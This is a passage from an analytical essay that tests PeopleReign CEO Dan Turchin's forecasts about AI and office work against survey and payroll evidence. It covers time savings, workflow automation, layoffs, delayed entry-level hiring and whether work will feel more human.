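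The revised study is also relevant to Turchin's soccer game story. He writes that the hours his product saves "don't stay at the office", but in Denmark about 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Payroll records through December 2024 ruled out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2%. Those records would miss a parent who slips out twenty minutes early, so Turchin's story may well be true, but it doesn't seem typical.

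Time that people spend on other tasks can still benefit their employer, though the benefit is hard to find in the accounts. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and 80% of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Tinkoff and colleagues also asked about costs in eleven business functions, including HR and IT. No more than 7% of respondents reported that AI had cut costs by 20% or more in any one function. The invented company cuts its support bill by 45% even after a fifth of the automated requests come back. Tickets are only part of HR and IT spending, but a real customer that saved that much would still be unusual, and PeopleReign would have good reason to name it.

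### Failed projects and the Google report

In May 2026, Turchin interviewed Matt Fitzpatrick, chief executive of Invisible Technologies, about the gap between AI's promise and its results. AI developers use the company's platform to improve their models. The notes to AI and the Future of Work's *From AI Hype to Real Deployment* (2026) credit the arguments to Fitzpatrick.

Fitzpatrick argued that most companies' AI projects fail because their data is a mess, because nobody has defined what good output would be, and because technology teams run them without the people who do the work. He also thinks companies should redesign a process from scratch instead of adding AI to the old one. This fits badly with PeopleReign's home page, which offers ready-made workflows and "30 days time to value". Both could be right if Fitzpatrick means work like insurance claims and PeopleReign's pitch is about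 tasks like password resets, which are much the same at every company.

McKinsey's survey supports the case for redesigning workflows. Nearly three-quarters of the companies that gained most from AI had fundamentally redesigned theirs, compared with a quarter of the rest. But Fitzpatrick used to run McKinsey's QuantumBlack Labs, so his view and the survey's findings are less independent than they appear.

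One chapter of the AI and the Future of Work episode is billed as explaining why 95% of enterprise AI projects "never reach production", but the episode notes give no source for the figure. In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents whose organizations use AI said they were scaling it across the enterprise. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since a company can abandon nineteen pilots and scale the twentieth. A buyer who hears the 95% figure from a vendor should ask what counts as a project.

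Turchin's part in Google Workspace's report *Beyond AI Optimism: Closing the Ambition Gap* is less clear. According to the notes for episode 413 of *AI and the Future of Work*, the report features his insights on AI adoption and on turning ambition into results. The invitation to download the report appears where other episodes' notes promote Freshworks and Box, so it may be advertising.

Google had already published survey findings under the same main title in December 2025. Snyder (2025), in *New global research*, summarized them without mentioning Turchin, so they shouldn't be credited to him. According to Google Cloud's *Beyond AI optimism*, the survey covered 2,643 decision-makers and office workers at organizations that had already started using AI. Only 3% of the organizations counted as highly transformed, and 72% were at an early stage. Google based these levels on how many uses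 a company had found for AI and how many departments used it, so they measure the extent of AI use rather than its benefits.

Snyder, who markets Workspace for Google, calls time savings "the fuel, not the finish line" and says better products matter more. Turchin thinks the whole point is to give employees time back. Time given back is the better test of employee service, because a company could use AI in every department and still make an employee wait two days to learn how much leave she has.

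## What he predicts for office work and employee support

Before ChatGPT existed, Turchin was forecasting what people would do with the time AI gave back. He was a guest on the Earley AI Podcast episode *Dan Turchin on AI and the Future of Work*, and its notes include the question of what will happen when automation gives people back a day a week. The notes are undated, but they link to Turchin's own interview of the host, Seth Earley, from September 2022. ChatGPT first comes up five episodes later in MyPodcastData's episode list, so Turchin probably recorded his episode that autumn.

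A day a week is more than the hour a day he had talked about in August. The same notes include a prediction that work will change more in the next 30 years than in the previous 300. This is a huge claim, since those 300 years include the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Nobody will be able to check it, even in 2052, because it doesn't specify how to measure change.

### The forecasts since ChatGPT

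His interviews from late 2024 are just as optimistic and no more precise. In September, the support industry group HDI described its conversation with him as about the complicated relationship between humans and machines. That month he also appeared on Alex Tsakiris's Skeptiko podcast, and PeopleReign advertised the episode with the line "Bots aren’t here to take your job". In November, Walther (2024), in *OpenAI Changes Everything*, introduced him as a believer in AI that will "uplift rather than diminish" work. The notes to Product Talk's December episode, *PeopleReign CEO on Humanizing Work Through Responsible AI* (2024), describe people moving from routine tasks to more creative roles. Hosts and marketers wrote these summaries, so the wording may not be his.

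Turchin gave a keynote called "when your colleague's a bot" to IT leaders in San Diego in October 2025. According to PeopleReign, he divided AI's development into four phases: forecasting; conversation; today's "agentic" phase, in which software acts by itself; and "metacognition", in which physical machines live alongside people and repair themselves. He also expects "worknets", teams that form around skills, to replace the traditional workforce.

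Turchin used the example of self-driving vehicles to answer fears about job losses. He said they account for 0.01% of commutes, while 8.1 million people work in human transport roles. He projects that by 2035 the vehicles' share of commutes will increase by 1,500% and there will be 103 million new jobs in fields such as urban planning, data analysis and ethics oversight.

These numbers don't support his point. A 1,500% increase would raise 0.01% to only 0.16%, or about one commute in 625, and people would still be driving nearly all the rest. So the example can't show what happens to drivers once machines do most of the driving. It also implies almost 13 new jobs for every existing transport job. PeopleReign's account doesn't give a country or a source for the 103 million. If he meant the United States, that would be more than half of all the people now working there.

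In an undated interview on the Aithos podcast, online by April 2026, Turchin was asked about the energy AI uses. He said he doubted people would still be using LLMs in five years, "maybe not even three years", according to PeopleReign. He expects quantum computing, better chips and neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, to make AI far more efficient. His forecast could embarrass his own industry, including PeopleReign, which bills its SupportGPT as an LLM.

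Turchin's most careful forecast appears in *Push to replace workers with AI faces backlash* (Gross, March 2026), which quotes him as saying that AI is delaying hiring now but will create more opportunities in the long run.

| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | AI will give the next billion employees back an hour a day | None | Can't fail without a deadline; Danish chatbot users saved a little over an hour a week in 2024 |
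| Probably autumn 2022 | Work will change more in 30 years than in the previous 300 | About 2052 | Too vague to check |
| September 2024 | Bots won't take people's jobs, and AI is creating jobs | None | Too vague to check |
| December 2024 | People will move from routine tasks to creative roles | None | Too vague to check |
| October 2025 | Worknets will replace the traditional workforce | None | Too vague to check |
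| October 2025 | Self-driving vehicles' share of commutes will rise 1,500%, with 103 million new jobs | 2035 | Checkable but not due; the jobs figure looks far too high |
| By April 2026 | People will no longer use LLMs for AI services | About 2029 to 2031 | Not due; LLMs still power the leading AI services |
| March 2026 | AI delays hiring now but creates more opportunities later | None | Some evidence for the delay; the recovery has no date |

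In January 2026, Turchin's company celebrated the retrospective episode of his podcast in a post. The lessons in that episode came from guests, so they don't count as his own forecasts.

### From answering questions to onboarding staff

Turchin's predictions about support work partly describe what his company is building. In the keynote, he described a progression from software that routes tickets to software that onboards new employees by itself. Eight months later, PeopleReign (2026) released Workflows, a tool for automating tasks that involve several systems.

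An administrator drags and drops the steps onto a visual canvas. For a new employee, the first step might be to create her accounts once HR records that she has accepted the offer. The software could then order a laptop through ServiceNow, ask her manager which files she needs and message her on Slack about benefits. Without the software, several people would split these jobs, and she might well spend her first morning without a password.

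The release also included the Action Script Assistant, which writes the code that connects these systems. An administrator describes in ordinary language what she wants, and the assistant prompts her for any missing details. PeopleReign says this cuts configuration from days to minutes. An unnamed chief information officer at an IT services company agreed, saying such tasks used to need "extensive development coordination".

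Turchin told Aithos that AI should take over "dull, dirty, and dangerous" tasks. But his own product writes integration code, which is skilled, fairly well-paid work that some people like, so it already goes beyond the chores he says people will be glad to lose.

The release describes what customers can build but doesn't report how many have automated onboarding or how often the process fails. Mistakes also matter more when software carries out tasks instead of just answering questions. If a virtual agent misquotes the leave policy, the employee can check it before booking a flight, but a faulty offboarding workflow could leave a former employee with access to the payroll system for months.

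### How routine requests are supposed to lead to better jobs

Put together, his interviews make an argument with four steps, each of which needs something else to be true:

1. Software takes over predictable requests, such as password resets. This assumes that predictable work can be separated from work that needs judgment.
2. Employees get back the time those requests used to take. This assumes that the software works and that people use it.
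3. They spend the time on more creative work. This assumes that employers leave the time with them instead of cutting posts.
4. Companies grow and create better jobs than the ones they automated. This assumes that AI won't do the new jobs too, and that people who lost the old ones can get them.

In the keynote, Turchin said that "what can be predicted is better left to machines", while judgment and empathy belong to people. A single support ticket often involves both. For example, an employee might make a routine request for a week off, then add that her father is dying. A good HR adviser would tell her about compassionate leave and perhaps offer to speak to her manager.

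A current model might mention compassionate leave as well, which raises a different problem for Turchin, because the work he reserves for people may shrink. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, predicted in early 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months, a deadline that falls in 2027. If Suleyman is even half right, the need for human judgment won't protect many office jobs.

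The economist Ben Jones supports Turchin's view better than Turchin's own examples do. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear, and that well-paid work concentrates at those bottlenecks. His one exception is a nightmare scenario involving mediocre AI rather than superintelligence. A support desk could create a small version of that scenario by replacing its staff with a virtual agent that solves only half the problems they did.

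People also have to use the software. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. Some probably had good reasons, such as a tool that didn't work, but the tools saved them no time on that work.

### Who keeps the saved time

Turchin's stories are about employees who ask for help, like the marketer who no longer loses her morning to a support request. The support worker who used to help her is in a different position, because answering those requests was their job.

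The invented company handles 10,000 tickets a month at $20 each, so a support desk of 20 people would handle 500 tickets per person. If a virtual agent takes 65% of the tickets, seven people can handle the rest. The monthly bill falls from $200,000 to $83,000 only if the other 13 leave the support payroll. If all 20 stay on the desk, the bill rises to $213,000 because the company must also pay for the software.

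The company could move the 13 to other roles, as Turchin would presumably recommend, but it would still pay their wages and would need enough useful work for all of them. PeopleReign advertises a 90% lower cost per ticket, and a finance director who buys the product for that reason will probably want a smaller payroll.

IBM's AskHR agent does much the same job as PeopleReign's. According to The Daily Upside's *Is AI Ready for the HR Jobs It's Taking Over?*, AI agents now answer 94% of IBM's HR questions, and the company has replaced hundreds of people with AI. IBM may have spent the savings on hiring elsewhere, which would fit Turchin's long-run forecast, but the new jobs would be little help to HR advisers who lost theirs and aren't able to do them.

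Turchin acknowledged to CIO that there is "a very real delay in hiring" because companies with AI often need fewer people in the same role to produce the same output. But he said that over time organizations will need more people with ideas, people who can inspire others, and people to build what society needs. On Aithos, he cited examples from the printing press to the internet and said that new industries had always brought better-paid and safer jobs.

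That answer is about the total number of jobs, and it may be correct, but it gives an employer no reason to leave the saved time with its current staff. Most of the Danish chatbot users put their saved time into other work, so even people who keep their jobs may not notice much extra free time.

He also said that employers increasingly understand that empathy and coaching are things "we don't want to automate", and are starting to say so. Their tone has changed. In June 2026 Gizmodo described chief executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, backing away from talk of replacing people. Huang now warns against discouraging future software engineers. But such statements don't commit employers to anything, and the business school IMD advises HR chiefs to stop promising that AI won't eliminate jobs, because staff won't believe them.

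In a survey by the training company Udacity, 91% of leaders said they wouldn't replace their teams with AI even if the technology made it possible, according to IT-Online. The result looks more reassuring, but the question was about replacing entire teams, so a manager willing to cut 13 out of 20 support workers could still answer no. The leaders' most common reasons were about the business, such as AI's inability to create new products and customers' preference for dealing with people.

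### Layoffs and the hiring delay

Turchin has better support for his argument that companies blame AI for layoffs with other causes. His example was UPS, which attributed part of a plan to cut 30,000 jobs to automation while it was also winding down its partnership with Amazon. The research firm Forrester hears similar stories from clients whose chief executives want to replace a fifth of their staff with AI. Forrester reports in *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* that nine out of ten such clients have no tested AI application ready to do the work.

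The layoff counts in the CIO article point the same way. RationalFX, a trading education platform, tied about 28.5% of 245,000 tech layoffs in 2025 to AI and automation, but only 4.7% of 30,700 in the first six weeks of 2026. Six weeks is a short period, and the counts depend on judging why a company let people go. They also leave out hires that companies decided not to make, which is where Turchin sees the effect.

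The best-known evidence on hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Bharat Chandar, Ruyu Chen and Erik Brynjolfsson, who also co-wrote the study of support agents. It used payroll records from the American company ADP and found that since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

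The researchers allowed for shocks that affected a whole company, so a bad year at a few big tech firms can't explain the gap. Employers could still have cut junior office hiring for another reason, such as higher interest rates. The Danish payroll records showed no large average effect on earnings or hours, but a slump confined to people in their early twenties could easily go unnoticed in an average.

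If AI is the cause, "delay" may be too gentle a word, because a company that hires no recruits for five years can't later make up the experience they would have gained. Support desks are a common first job in IT, and new recruits learn the systems by resetting passwords and fixing laptops. Dimitri Boylan, whose company Avature sells HR software, made a similar point in the CIO article, saying that companies hire many juniors and train the ones who become their middle and senior staff. In Avature's survey, 76% of HR practitioners were at least moderately concerned that AI would reduce entry-level hiring.

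Forecasters at the prediction platform Metaculus are more pessimistic than Turchin, who expects 103 million new jobs by 2035. In a May 2026 Lawfare podcast, Metaculus chief executive Deger Turan discussed forecasts that overall employment might fall by that year, with particular pressure on entry-level workers. He also described a "wage paradox", in which fewer jobs might come with higher pay. In that case, Turchin could be right that the remaining work will be better but still overestimate how many people will have it.

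### Whether work will feel more human

Many workers expect the opposite of what Turchin promises. Georgia CEO's *63% of Workers Say AI Will Make the Workplace Feel Less Human* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans, 42% of whom also named dehumanization as one of the biggest workforce problems linked to AI. The survey came from Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder to people who may be worried about their jobs. It measured expectations, which could be wrong.

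Turchin thinks companies cause some of this anxiety by treating software like staff. On Aithos he complained about AI systems with names, birthdays and photos, and said people should think of AI as "math and statistics at scale". This is sensible advice, though he called the bot a colleague in his keynote, and the chatbot on PeopleReign's website opens with "Hello! I'm ReignBrain".

His most practical proposal is that employees pledge to disclose when and how AI helped with their work. He argues that nobody should suffer for using modern tools, and that managers need to know how staff use AI before they can write sensible rules. But an employee who reports that AI now does half her job in ten minutes is also telling her employer that it may need fewer people like her, so she would be wise to ask what will happen to her job before she signs the pledge.
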